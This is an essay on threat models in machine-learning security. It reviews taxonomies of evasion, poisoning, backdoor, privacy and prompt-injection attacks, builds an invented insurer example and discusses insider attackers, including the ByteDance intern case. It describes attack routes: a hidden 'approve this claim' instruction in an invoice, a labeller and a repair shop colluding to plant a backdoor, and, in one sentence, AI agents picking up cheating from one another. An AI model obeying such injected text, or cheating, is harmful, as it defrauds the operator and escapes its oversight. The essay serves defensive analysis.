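# Attackers missing from machine-learning security taxonomies, and how to build a fuller attacker typology

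## Threat models and the usual ways of sorting attackers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the early work was on spam filters. A filter learns from past email which words tend to appear in spam, and spammers respond by misspelling those words or padding their messages with harmless ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first research on such tricks to 2004. The field now also covers image recognition, malware detection and language models that read documents and act on what they find.

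A threat model states what needs protection, from whom, and what those attackers can do and know. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes it more briefly as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". Engineering teams write the threat model early because they use it to set security objectives, look for weak points and choose defences. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) calls it a backbone of secure development.

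*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers also need threat models to test defences properly, because without one, a defence's inventors can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. Researchers who try to break a defence must keep to its threat model too. If a team claims that its image classifier will withstand changes up to a stated size, rivals who fool it with changes measured in some other way may have learned something useful, but they have not broken the defence.

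A taxonomy sorts attacks or attackers into categories along stated dimensions. In machine-learning security, the usual dimensions are the attacker's goal, access to the system and knowledge of it, and the stage at which the attack happens. These taxonomies seldom sort by who the attacker is.

### The basic attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The standard illustration is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

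Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or with the model in training, to change how the model behaves later. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent one, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A simple filter that ignores word order and has learned to accept the innocent message will also let the sales pitch through.

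A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in an image. The model works normally on other inputs, so the tampering is hard to notice.

Model theft, also called model extraction, means copying a model without its owner's consent, usually by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the answers. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and reconstruction recovers a record's contents. In a questionnaire reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about several of these attacks.

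Prompt injection is an attack that emerged with language models. An application built on such a model combines the developer's instructions and outside text in one prompt, so an attacker can write outside text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct when the system's own user enters the hostile text, and indirect when the attacker puts it in a web page, email or document that the system will later read. This distinction follows the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

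### Stage, access, knowledge and goal

Much of the later sorting goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a paper from a group at Berkeley. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. The paper sorts attacks on this system along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation. Influence is whether an attack changes what the model learns (causative) or looks for mistakes the model already makes (exploratory). Specificity ranges from attacks on one chosen input to attacks for which any error will do. Security violation is whether an attack lets harm through (integrity) or makes the system unusable (availability). Two values on each axis give eight classes of attack.

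The influence axis separates attackers who act before the model has learned its rules from those who act after. Different defences work at each stage, and a table in the 2006 paper matches them to the attacks. Against causative attacks it lists regularisation, a penalty on complicated rules that makes it harder for a few odd examples to distort the model. Against exploratory attacks it lists hiding information from the attacker. The group called these proposals speculative, but the method of pairing each class of attack with its own defences lasted. Their 2010 paper formalised the reasoning by treating security as a game, in which influence determines the order of moves and the other two axes determine how much each outcome harms the defender.

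Later surveys mostly distinguish between training and deployment, though some now use finer divisions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that "poisoning" is too vague, since an attacker may poison the original training data, the documents a system looks up, an agent's memory or the monitoring logs.

Access is a matter of how much of the system the attacker can read or change. For the Berkeley group this mainly meant a share of the training data, and their 2006 paper works through a small case. A detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the traffic it has seen and treats everything outside as suspicious. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants a forbidden point accepted keeps adding points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target, and the sphere creeps towards it.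 If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and receives no more, moving the sphere by $D$ times its radius takes at least

$$M = N(e^{D} - 1)$$

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius costs the attacker about 1,700 points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. A defender can compare detectors on such a figure, and it holds for anyone able to place the points, whatever their name or motive.

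The group cites a similar, older theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. It shows that a learner can keep its error rate down to $\epsilon$ in general only if an adversary controls less than $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training points. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the data.

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis of attackers' access from the learning algorithm to the whole path that data takes, in which sensors collect it, software processes it, the model produces an output and another system acts on that output. This let them separate an attacker who can edit the pixels a model receives from one who can only hold a printed picture up to the camera. The second attacker can still succeed. In one experiment they describe, an image classifier still misread adversarial examples after the researchers had printed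 and photographed them. For attacks on training, they ranked attackers by strength, from those who can only read the data, through those who can insert or alter examples, to those who can change the learning algorithm. They treated the question of who can access the data and the model on the machines that host them during training as a traditional access control problem outside their scope.

The attacker's knowledge took longer to become a dimension. In 2006 the Berkeley group listed the value of secrecy as an open question, and in 2010 they assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often a good deal about the training data. When unsure, they preferred to overestimate the attacker. The terms now in use are white-box for an attacker who knows everything about the system, black-box for one who sees only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box for anything in between.

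The term "white-box" was used more loosely at first. Papernot and colleagues applied it to any attacker with even partial inside information. Biggio and Roli divided knowledge into four parts, the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the parameters (the numbers the model has learned), and kept "white-box" for an attacker who has all four. They also doubted that any attacker knows nothing, since someone attacking an animal classifier at least knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

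The main use of the knowledge dimension is worst-case testing. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one, but not the reverse. They tie this to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The dimension measures only information, so people in very different positions can get the same value. Papernot and colleagues mention an "internal adversary", but only as someone better informed than an eavesdropper on the network. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still puts insider threats under white-box, alongside leaked models and models that anyone may download.

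The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. The maker of a malware detector cares a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and perhaps very little about the opposite error. The Berkeley group listed only attacks on integrity and availability. Papernot and colleagues added confidentiality and privacy, which cover model theft and membership inference. Biggio and Roli then drew a grid whose columns are the attacker's goals and whose rows show whether the attacker can alter training data or only the inputs to a finished model. Backdoors share a cell with other poisoning attacks on integrity, even when the attacker has planted the backdoor in a ready-made model and published that model for download.

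Biggio and Roli also showed how the dimensions fit together. The best attack is the solution to

$$\max_{D' \in \Phi} A(D', \theta)$$

where $D'$ is a set of doctored samples, $\Phi$ is the range of changes the attacker can make, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows and $A$ is a score for how well the attack meets its goal. Fix those terms and two defences face the same test. Leave them loose and the results mislead, as they did in 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past one nonlinear version of it, and they put this down to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli's explanation is duller: the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attack designed for nonlinear models soon defeated such models, and Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used it to show that PDF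 detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

The argument still applies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and other machines acting in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different threat models.

### How a taxonomy becomes a checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance only for testing defences against adversarial examples. They said that a threat model typically covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They deliberately excluded attackers who corrupt the data pipeline, plant a backdoor or alter the model's weights, because no defence against adversarial examples could be expected to stop them.

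Other researchers adopted the same headings. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) credits Carlini and colleagues and covers goals, capabilities and knowledge in a few sentences. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes the same three headings from an earlier paper, as does *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), which counts any wrong answer as success and assumes that the adversary knows the whole model and may change inputs at will. This is enough for a paper about a defence algorithm, but the headings don't include the attacker's identity, so nothing prompts an author who uses them to consider it.

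The habit carried over into tools for companies. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) define an attacker as an individual, group or state, but their threat model consists of numbered lists of access and knowledge. The eleven kinds of access range from the entire pipeline to whatever a sensor picks up. Security experts helped them rank attack attributes for a severity score, and they extended a program that traces possible attack routes through a company's network. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, come closer to asking about people. They list motives such as revenge and financial gain, and attackers from hobbyists to states, and they ask at the data stage whether only authorised personnel had access. But they classify attacks by knowledge,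 specificity, time and goal.

Standards bodies give such lists more weight. Vassilev and colleagues intend the NIST taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev says its new index of attacks will help industry build compliance-checking products and universities develop courses. Audits based on the taxonomy are therefore likely to omit any category it omits.

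Some recent papers add to the list. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by persistence and position as well as by knowledge and goal. Position means whether the attacker is an outsider, a partly trusted user or someone in the supply chain. The survey says that most earlier surveys characterise adversaries by goal alone, which is unfair to Papernot and colleagues, from whom it borrows the design of its own scale.

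### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

The following insurer and its figures are invented. The insurer runs a claims assistant, a language model that reads customers' documents and can approve payments of up to 500 euros. It took another company's model and fine-tuned it (trained it further for its own task) on 200,000 examples. It bought 40,000 of those examples from a labelling vendor, a firm that sells data with the right answers attached. Twelve engineers can change the assistant, 300 claims staff use it and 50,000 customers send it documents.

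The usual dimensions classify many attacks on this system well. A customer who hides the instruction "approve this claim" in white type on an invoice is attempting indirect prompt injection, at deployment, with black-box knowledge and an integrity goal. If the customer retouches a photograph of a dented car instead, the attack is evasion and the rest of the classification stays the same. A member of the claims staff who types the hostile instruction into the assistant is attempting direct prompt injection. To plant a backdoor, someone has to act earlier and slip in training examples in which every claim that names a certain repair shop is approved.

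The purchased examples make up a fifth of the fine-tuning data. By Kearns and Li's theorem, a learner facing an adversary with that much control cannot in general guarantee an error rate below 25%. The theorem concerns the worst case for a classifier that learns from scratch, so the figure is only a rough indication of how vulnerable a fine-tuned language model is. A backdoor tied to one repair shop might leave the overall error rate almost unchanged. The usual scheme would classify the attack by its stage (training), access (write access to 20% of the data) and goal (integrity). The classification would be the same whether the vendor's owner, one of its labellers or a thief with a stolen password tampered with the data.

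## Listing everyone who can reach the system and what each can touch

To tell apart the labelling vendor's owner, the labeller and the thief with the stolen password, an analyst has to start by listing the people who can reach the system. The simplest way is to follow the data and the model from their origins to their daily use and record what each person can read or change at each step.

*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a good first list. Its threat model has seven fields, one of which is role, meaning who the adversary is.

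### Eight roles along the pipeline

In their account, raw data comes from data owners, who may share personal records, software repositories or text scraped from the internet. A data provider gathers this material and turns it into a training set and a test set. Owners and providers can both poison the training data, but a provider that plants a backdoor can also keep the trigger out of the test set.

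A code provider writes the third-party libraries used for training and testing, such as PyTorch, and can hide malicious code in them. A model provider publishes a model design or a pretrained model, often on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and can put a backdoor in it. The model trainer combines the data, the code and the starting model, and can tamper with the training settings.

The model owner holds and evaluates the finished model, and can alter it before handing it to a service provider. The service provider runs the model and answers queries, but can also deploy a tampered version or probe the model for information about its training data. The client sends queries and may use them to copy the model or extract private information.

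One organisation can hold several of these roles. The invented insurer trains, owns and runs its assistant, and supplies some of the data. Its twelve engineers and 300 claims staff appear in the list only as part of the company.

### The seven fields

The complete threat model is a tuple, an ordered list with one entry per field:

$$\mathrm{TM} = (\mathrm{Obj}, \mathrm{Role}, \mathrm{Cap}, \mathrm{Opt}, K_M, I, K_D)$$

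| Field | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (Obj) | Which attack the adversary wants to carry out | Evasion, poisoning, backdoor, model theft, several attacks on privacy, unfair treatment of groups |
| Role | Who the adversary is | The eight roles above |
| Capability (Cap) | Whether the adversary departs from the procedure for the role | Honest-but-curious, malicious |
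| Optimisation (Opt) | Whether the adversary adjusts later queries to earlier answers | Adaptive, non-adaptive |
| Model knowledge ($K_M$) | What the adversary knows of the model and sees of its output | No access, black-box, grey-box, white-box; under black-box and grey-box, the final label only, the top few scores or all scores |
| Interaction ($I$) | How many queries the adversary can send | None, one, a fixed number, unlimited |
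| Data knowledge ($K_D$) | How far the adversary's own data overlaps with the training data, and whether the adversary has the right answers for testing an attack | No access, or no, partial or full overlap; with or without right answers |

Separating knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data helps classify suppliers. A labelling vendor may know nothing about the model but hold a fifth of its training data, so it doesn't fit well on a single scale from black-box to white-box.

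### Where staff and careless people would go

The capability field has only two values, honest-but-curious and malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the procedure for its role but exploits everything it sees, while a malicious party departs from the procedure. Other researchers call these "passive" and "active", which are clearer terms because the field describes conduct, not motive. Under Duddu and colleagues' scheme, a client can steal a model and still count as honest-but-curious, because stealing it takes only queries, which clients are supposed to send.

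A claims handler might paste a customer's file into a public chatbot to get a quick summary. The scheme classes him as malicious if the company forbids this, because he has departed from the procedure, and as honest-but-curious if the company has no rule about it, even though he isn't acting out of curiosity. Neither label helps the person who has to stop it happening again.

The two values clearly merge careless staff with thieves, in the sense used here of putting two attackers who call for different defences in one category. They are enough for a mathematical guarantee, because a system that stays secure against a party who may do anything also stays secure against that party's accidents. But few companies can afford to treat all 300 claims staff as enemies, and the cheaper measures depend on motive. A warning on the screen, for example, may stop a careless handler but will do nothing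 about a thief.

The role field has a similar problem with staff. An engineer at the insurer would go under "model trainer", and a claims handler would go under "client" with the customers, although a handler, unlike a customer, can open other people's claims. Duddu and colleagues let analysts add a role and state its capability, knowledge and interaction, so an analyst who notices the gap can easily fill it.

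Their check was unlikely to reveal this omission. To show that the threat model is comprehensive, they fitted it to hundreds of published papers on attacks, including 95 on evasion and 74 on data reconstruction. But papers written under the usual scheme rarely feature a careless clerk, so a threat model can fit all of them and still leave him out.

Other published lists fill some of the gaps. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed language-model systems, includes an insider with privileged access, either at the cloud company or among the developers. But its entry on tampering with fine-tuning data groups an insider with an outsider who has taken over a developer's login. The two also need different defences, since a second check at login may stop the outsider but not an insider who can legitimately pass it.

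*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) keeps a section for employees and contractors with privileged access, separate from other risks.

Outside evaluators are another group with no role among the eight. AI companies let them test models before release, and some get more access than customers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes levels of access that run from queries alone, through the model's weights and inner workings, to "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. It also says that in practice evaluators have rarely if ever received training data or model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers the risks of giving them more access. An evaluator could misuse a model. One who reviews several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how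 between them, and neither "malicious" nor "honest-but-curious" describes that kind of harm well.

### How attackers can help one another

Duddu and colleagues designed their fields to study collusion, which they define as explicit coordination between adversaries so that the outcome of one attack improves another. In their opening example, one attacker wants an adversarial example and sends the model many queries before one succeeds. The failed queries are useless to him, but a second attacker, who wants to copy the model, can use every query and its answer as training data. The two can therefore trade, or share the cost of the queries.

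In test-time collusion, both parties attack a finished model and one passes knowledge to the other. Many privacy attacks begin with a shadow model, an imitation of the target that the attacker trains and then studies. The imitation is better if the attacker has data resembling the target's training data or knows how the target works. An accomplice can obtain either through a separate attack.

In train-test collusion, one party poisons the training data so that a client can later run a more effective privacy attack on the finished model. The poison works mainly by making the model memorise more. Membership inference depends on the model behaving differently on records it has memorised than on records it has never seen, so the poisoner adds unusual examples, or examples chosen to widen the gap between seen and unseen records or between groups of people.

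Duddu and colleagues predicted which attacks can combine by listing the factors that each attack changes and the factors that each depends on. For example, if poisoning raises a factor and membership inference works better when that factor is high, they predict that the two can combine. If membership inference works worse, they predict that the two can't. They draw no conclusion about attacks that share no factor. The rule agreed with the 40 papers they had collected on combining attacks, but this is weak support because they also took the factors from earlier research. Their tests of five pairs for which they found no earlier work are stronger evidence.

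All five tests used image models. In the results, "attribute inference" means working out a sensitive detail about a person, such as sex, and "distribution inference" means working out a proportion in the training data, such as the share of men.

| First attack | Second attack | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model theft | Hinders | With 25,000 queries, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 89.6% to 84.4% on a set with 10 kinds of picture, and from 66.6% to 40.1% on a set with 100 kinds (lowest poisoning rate) |
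| Model theft | Distribution inference | Helps | Accuracy in telling a 45% share from a 55% share rose from 70% to at least 98% on one set of face photographs, and from 55% to at least 91% on another |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | Helps | At a fixed low rate of false alarms, the share of training records found rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% when the attacker used more reconstructed records |
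| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Helps | A score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect rose from 69.3 to 74.0 on one set of faces and from 62.9 to 67.4 on the other |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Helps | Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 87.7% in the best case and from 60.5% to 71.1% in the weakest |

All five predictions held, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The gain in distribution inference from model theft is very large, even allowing for a baseline that varied by about 15 points between runs. The gain in membership inference is small, and on the second set of pictures it was tiny (2.5% to 2.8%).

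The poisoning result is harder to interpret because poisoning also damaged the original models. On the harder set, their accuracy dropped from 62% to 34%, so the thief was copying a much worse model. The paper also gives two ranges for the poisoning rate, 0.05% to 0.2% in the text and 5% to 20% in the results table. The higher figures fit the damage better. Duddu and colleagues call the method a heuristic based on correlations and leave a full test on other kinds of model to future work.

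Their analysis of which attackers need help is the most useful part for someone listing parties with access. They find that an accomplice becomes less valuable as the attacker's own access grows. An attacker who can read the model's weights doesn't need anyone to steal the model for him, and one who already holds the whole training set gains nothing from reconstructed records. At the insurer, an engineer could act alone, while a customer would gain a great deal from an accomplice inside the company.

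The definition requires coordination, but an attacker can benefit from someone else's actions without it. In the reconstruction experiments, the second attacker received some training records. A clerk who mistakenly uploaded the same records to a public website would help that attacker just as much, and probably more, because the originals contain no reconstruction errors. The definition excludes the clerk, as well as AI agents that pick up cheating from one another without agreeing to.

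### Asking who has access

A list of roles shows only who might have access to a system, so somebody has to ask who actually does, and the answers depend heavily on what they ask.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about the systems they worked on, to find out whether real companies grant the access that academic attacks assume. They collected the answers between April and July 2023 and published them at a security conference in August 2024. The results are now dated, partly because the team did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

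Of the participants, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. For the model itself, 75.5% reported no third-party access and 7.7% reported public access. Running systems were much more open, as third parties could send queries in 39.5% of cases and see outputs in 49.1%.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with a survey of research on poisoning. Of the 16 poisoning papers in that survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Twenty of 32 papers on backdoors used the same range. Few of the practitioners drew a similar share of their data from public sources, as most used either very little public data or a great deal. The team concluded that researchers tend to credit attackers with too much power.

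Some of their other figures point to possible attackers who don't need access to the company's data. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, which gives the model provider a way to attack. And 88.8% used open-source code, so most projects had code providers whom the project's managers had probably never met.

Participants also used "not accessible" loosely. Among those who said outsiders could not reach their training data, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources. As Grosse and colleagues point out, anyone able to edit those sources could reach the data before the company collected it.

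The question's wording also limits the headline figure. The paper distinguishes access "within a company", which covers employees and clients, from third-party access, which means access by anyone. The questionnaire asked how accessible each component was to third parties, and the analysis counted only third-party access. A company where every employee could edit the training data might truthfully have answered "not accessible at all". So the 71.6% is roughly the share of companies that believe outsiders can't get at the data, not the share that are safe from poisoning.

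Putting employees and clients together also merges people with very different access. At the insurer, an engineer can replace the whole training set, while a customer can send in an invoice. A participant could reasonably have classed the labelling vendor as either a third party or part of the company's own operation.

The questionnaire offered a middle answer, "under access control", which would cover many of the people this section is concerned with, such as staff, contractors and vendors with a login. The published results give no separate figure for that answer. The two figures they do give add up to 78.2%, and the remaining 21.8% may include people who chose the middle answer as well as people who skipped the question.

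None of this undermines the study for its intended purpose, which was to test academic threat models that mostly describe outsiders. The study also warns that the answers cover only the channels that practitioners know about. But the figure is misleading if it is taken as a measure of all access.

An earlier questionnaire of 139 practitioners, by much the same team, shows how a focus on outsiders can miss attackers who already have access. When participants explained why they thought poisoning irrelevant, the most common reason, with 14 mentions, was that outsiders had no access to the data. "No one can access the training samples," one wrote. But another participant had seen poisoning happen. A partner company's employees, who had access to the training data because they were hired to label it, felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. Grosse and colleagues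 counted this as one of only two reported cases of poisoning.

It is better to ask who can perform an action than whether a particular party can. An analyst who asks "Who can add, change or delete a training example, or write something that later becomes one?" will identify labellers, claims staff and customers, who would be missed by asking "Can third parties access the training data?" The same approach works for code, weights, prompts and logs. The analyst can then compare the answers with the suppliers' contracts and the list of live accounts, which may still include people who left last month.

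Even a careful inquiry may leave gaps in what is known about suppliers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports industry interviews in which one participant explained that a company can visit a data centre and examine its systems but must still take its security on trust. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 government summit on software supply chains could not see what data models had learned from. They thought that an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, would be valuable. Until suppliers provide one, "unknown" is a legitimate entry in an access table, and more useful than "none".

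Companies can also be unaware of AI tools that their own staff use. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) urges special care over these tools, known as shadow AI. A list of approved systems won't include them, so the analyst has to ask staff what they use.

### Drawing the system with the people who run it

An interview can reveal parties that a form leaves out. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant described a project, drew its pipeline and then discussed how someone might attack it.

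Academic papers usually study one model by itself, but the participants described whole workflows. Eleven presented their projects as a sequence of steps, and six mentioned several models or several pipelines. A drawing of the workflow is a good basis for a list of parties, because somebody runs each step and somebody supplies its inputs.

The participants also mixed attacks on machine learning with ordinary computer security. One started with evasion and ended up talking about access keys. When the interviewers brought up backdoors, another could think of only one way to get one into his models, through "python modules that are somewhat wicked", and he drew an arrow to the modules. Bieringer and colleagues had meant backdoors in neural networks, and they attributed his answer to the ambiguity of the word. But the answer was sensible, because malicious library code can change how a model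 behaves. Duddu and colleagues gave code providers a role of their own for that reason four years later. The distinction between the two kinds of security matters in a research paper on learning algorithms, but it can do harm in an access list because it gives the analyst a reason to leave out a thief who logs in.

The interviews also show that practitioners' own lists of attackers can be incomplete. Four of the 15 placed responsibility for these attacks elsewhere. One called them a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the main weakness was a client with compromised systems. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One said "Internal threats, external threats" and added little more. The 15 people all worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, so these counts are weak evidence about industry as a whole. Still, the answers suggest that an analyst should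 go through the drawing box by box and ask for names or job titles at each one.

It also helps to involve both security and machine-learning experts. When the interviewers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) asked security staff about language models, they introduced five risks specific to the technology themselves, because the participants were not necessarily machine-learning experts. Machine-learning engineers, in turn, tend to know less about security. Of the 139 practitioners in the earlier questionnaire, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% of security.

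### Which routes attackers take

An access table for a large company could have hundreds of entries, so the analyst needs a way to rank them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues for ranking by the resources each attack would require. A gradient here measures how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, and computing them exactly requires the model's weights. The paper argues that real attackers choose whichever working method requires the fewest resources, usually something simpler than computing gradients.

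For evidence, they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its deployed detector of phishing sites, which imitate real web pages to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team closely examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

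Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, which favors the winners even though their attack may well have taken more time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

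It is still unsettled whether real attackers compute gradients. The team's answer in its conference slides was "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders lack access to the gradients of models that detect network intrusions, and that there is still no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a system.

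The phishing evidence consists of web pages that outsiders put up and a detector examined. An employee who altered the detector's training data or copied its weights would leave no trace in those pages. The finding that attackers use simple tricks therefore applies only to outsiders. Insiders have less reason to avoid gradient-based attacks, because an engineer who already has the weights can compute gradients with little effort.

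Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models to describe the whole system. In one of their cases, Facebook's spam detection, a spammer has to get past several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. Similarly, a customer of the insurer who fools the assistant still has to get past any checks between approval and payment. The access table should include those checks and name the people who can switch them off.

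### The insurer's access table

Suppose the 160,000 examples the insurer did not buy come from its own past claims, with the customer's documents as the input and the claims handler's decision as the right answer. Suppose also that the vendor employs 25 labellers, that the insurer rents its computers from a cloud company, and that an outside firm tests the assistant once a year. The shares in the last column are averages.

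| Party | Nearest role in Duddu and colleagues' list | Can read | Can change | Share of the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 customers | Client, data owner | Replies about their own claims | Documents they send in, some of which become training examples | 0.0016% each |
| 300 claims staff | Client, data owner | Customers' files, the assistant's answers | Instructions they type, decisions that become training labels | 0.27% each |
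| 12 engineers | Model trainer, model owner | Data, code, weights and logs | All of these, and the payment limit | 100% |
| Labelling vendor | Data provider | 40,000 documents | Labels on those documents | 20% for the company, 0.8% for each labeller |
| Supplier of the original model | Model provider | Nothing at the insurer | The model, before the insurer downloads it | None |
| Authors of code libraries | Code provider | Whatever their code can send out | Training and running of the model | None directly |
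| Cloud company's administrators | Service provider | Unknown; possibly everything stored | Unknown; possibly everything stored | Unknown |
| Outside testers | No role | Weights and logs during the test | Nothing, if the insurer grants read-only access | None |
| The assistant | No role | Customers' documents and files | Claim decisions, payments up to 500 euros | None so far |

Customers and claims staff have a second role as contributors to the training data, and 80% of the examples came from their ordinary dealings with the company. This role is easy to overlook because nobody gave them permission to edit the data. An engineer asked whether outsiders can access the training data would probably say no.

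The last column can be compared with the 10–30% assumed in academic work. The vendor as a company falls within that range, but a single labeller, at 0.8%, falls far below it, and a claims handler is lower still. Both still belong on the list, because a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

A thief with a stolen password has no row of his own, because he has the same access as the password's owner. The same is true of an engineer who left in March but whose account still works in June. To cover both cases, every row needs a note on how someone else could come to use that access and how quickly the insurer would find out. The note matters most for the twelve engineers, whose accounts can reach everything.

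The assistant's row will also change if the insurer retrains on recent claims. The assistant will have decided many of those claims, so its decisions, including its mistakes, will become training examples.

Finally, Duddu and colleagues' work on collusion is a reason to consider the table's rows in pairs. A labeller at the vendor can mark every claim that names a certain repair shop as approved, but he gains nothing from this alone. The shop's owner can send customers home with inflated invoices, but the assistant may reject them. If the two work together, the labels create a backdoor and the shop's invoices trigger it, for up to 500 euros a claim. Nine rows make 36 pairs, and the first to examine are those in which one party can act before training and the other after it.

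## Adding insiders

The insurer's twelve engineers can change almost everything in the access table, and so could a burglar who had copied their passwords. Both would fall into the same class under the usual dimensions, which doesn't help the insurer decide whom to check, or how.

A malicious engineer has several advantages over an outside intruder. He has legitimate authority, so nobody asks why he is editing the training code. He can spread a change over months of ordinary work, while the intruder has to finish before someone resets the passwords. He knows his reviewers, including any who approve changes without reading them. He may also help to run the logs, and colleagues may ask him to explain odd entries.

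### Four kinds of insider

A malicious insider is an employee or contractor who decides for himself to abuse his access, perhaps for money or out of resentment. He has all of these advantages and needs no contact with anyone outside, so there may be no messages or payments to find.

A coerced or recruited insider acts for someone else, who has threatened, paid or persuaded him. The outsider can supply things the employee lacks the skill to make, such as a set of poisoned examples. But the two have to communicate, and a coerced employee may want a way out. A company can defend against coercion by letting staff report threats without fear of dismissal, though this would not stop an employee who steals willingly.

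An impersonated insider is an honest employee whose account an outsider has stolen. In the terms used here, the employee is a compromised party and the thief is still an outsider, but the software accepts his commands as if he were an insider. His other advantages are weak. He has to learn the team's habits from its files and keep the employee from noticing him. A phone call to the employee about an odd change may be enough to expose him.

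A recently departed insider has no formal authority, but he may still have a working login, an access key on his own laptop, or a friend on the team who will do him a favour. He also remembers who reviews what. He may have altered something before he left, and closing his account won't undo that.

The label "white-box, training" merges all four, even though the measures that stop one can fail against another. Employees who make unintentional mistakes call for still other measures.

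### The ByteDance intern

One of the most detailed public accounts of an insider attacking model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In a notice to staff on 5 November 2024, the company said that an intern had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs in June and July, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. ByteDance had dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August, and TechNode (2024) reported that it was suing him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said that the interference had not affected its official projects or other business.

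Tian at first denied it. Company insiders quoted in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, said he blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. By October 2026 he had changed his account, saying on a podcast that he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern was taking computing time from others. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

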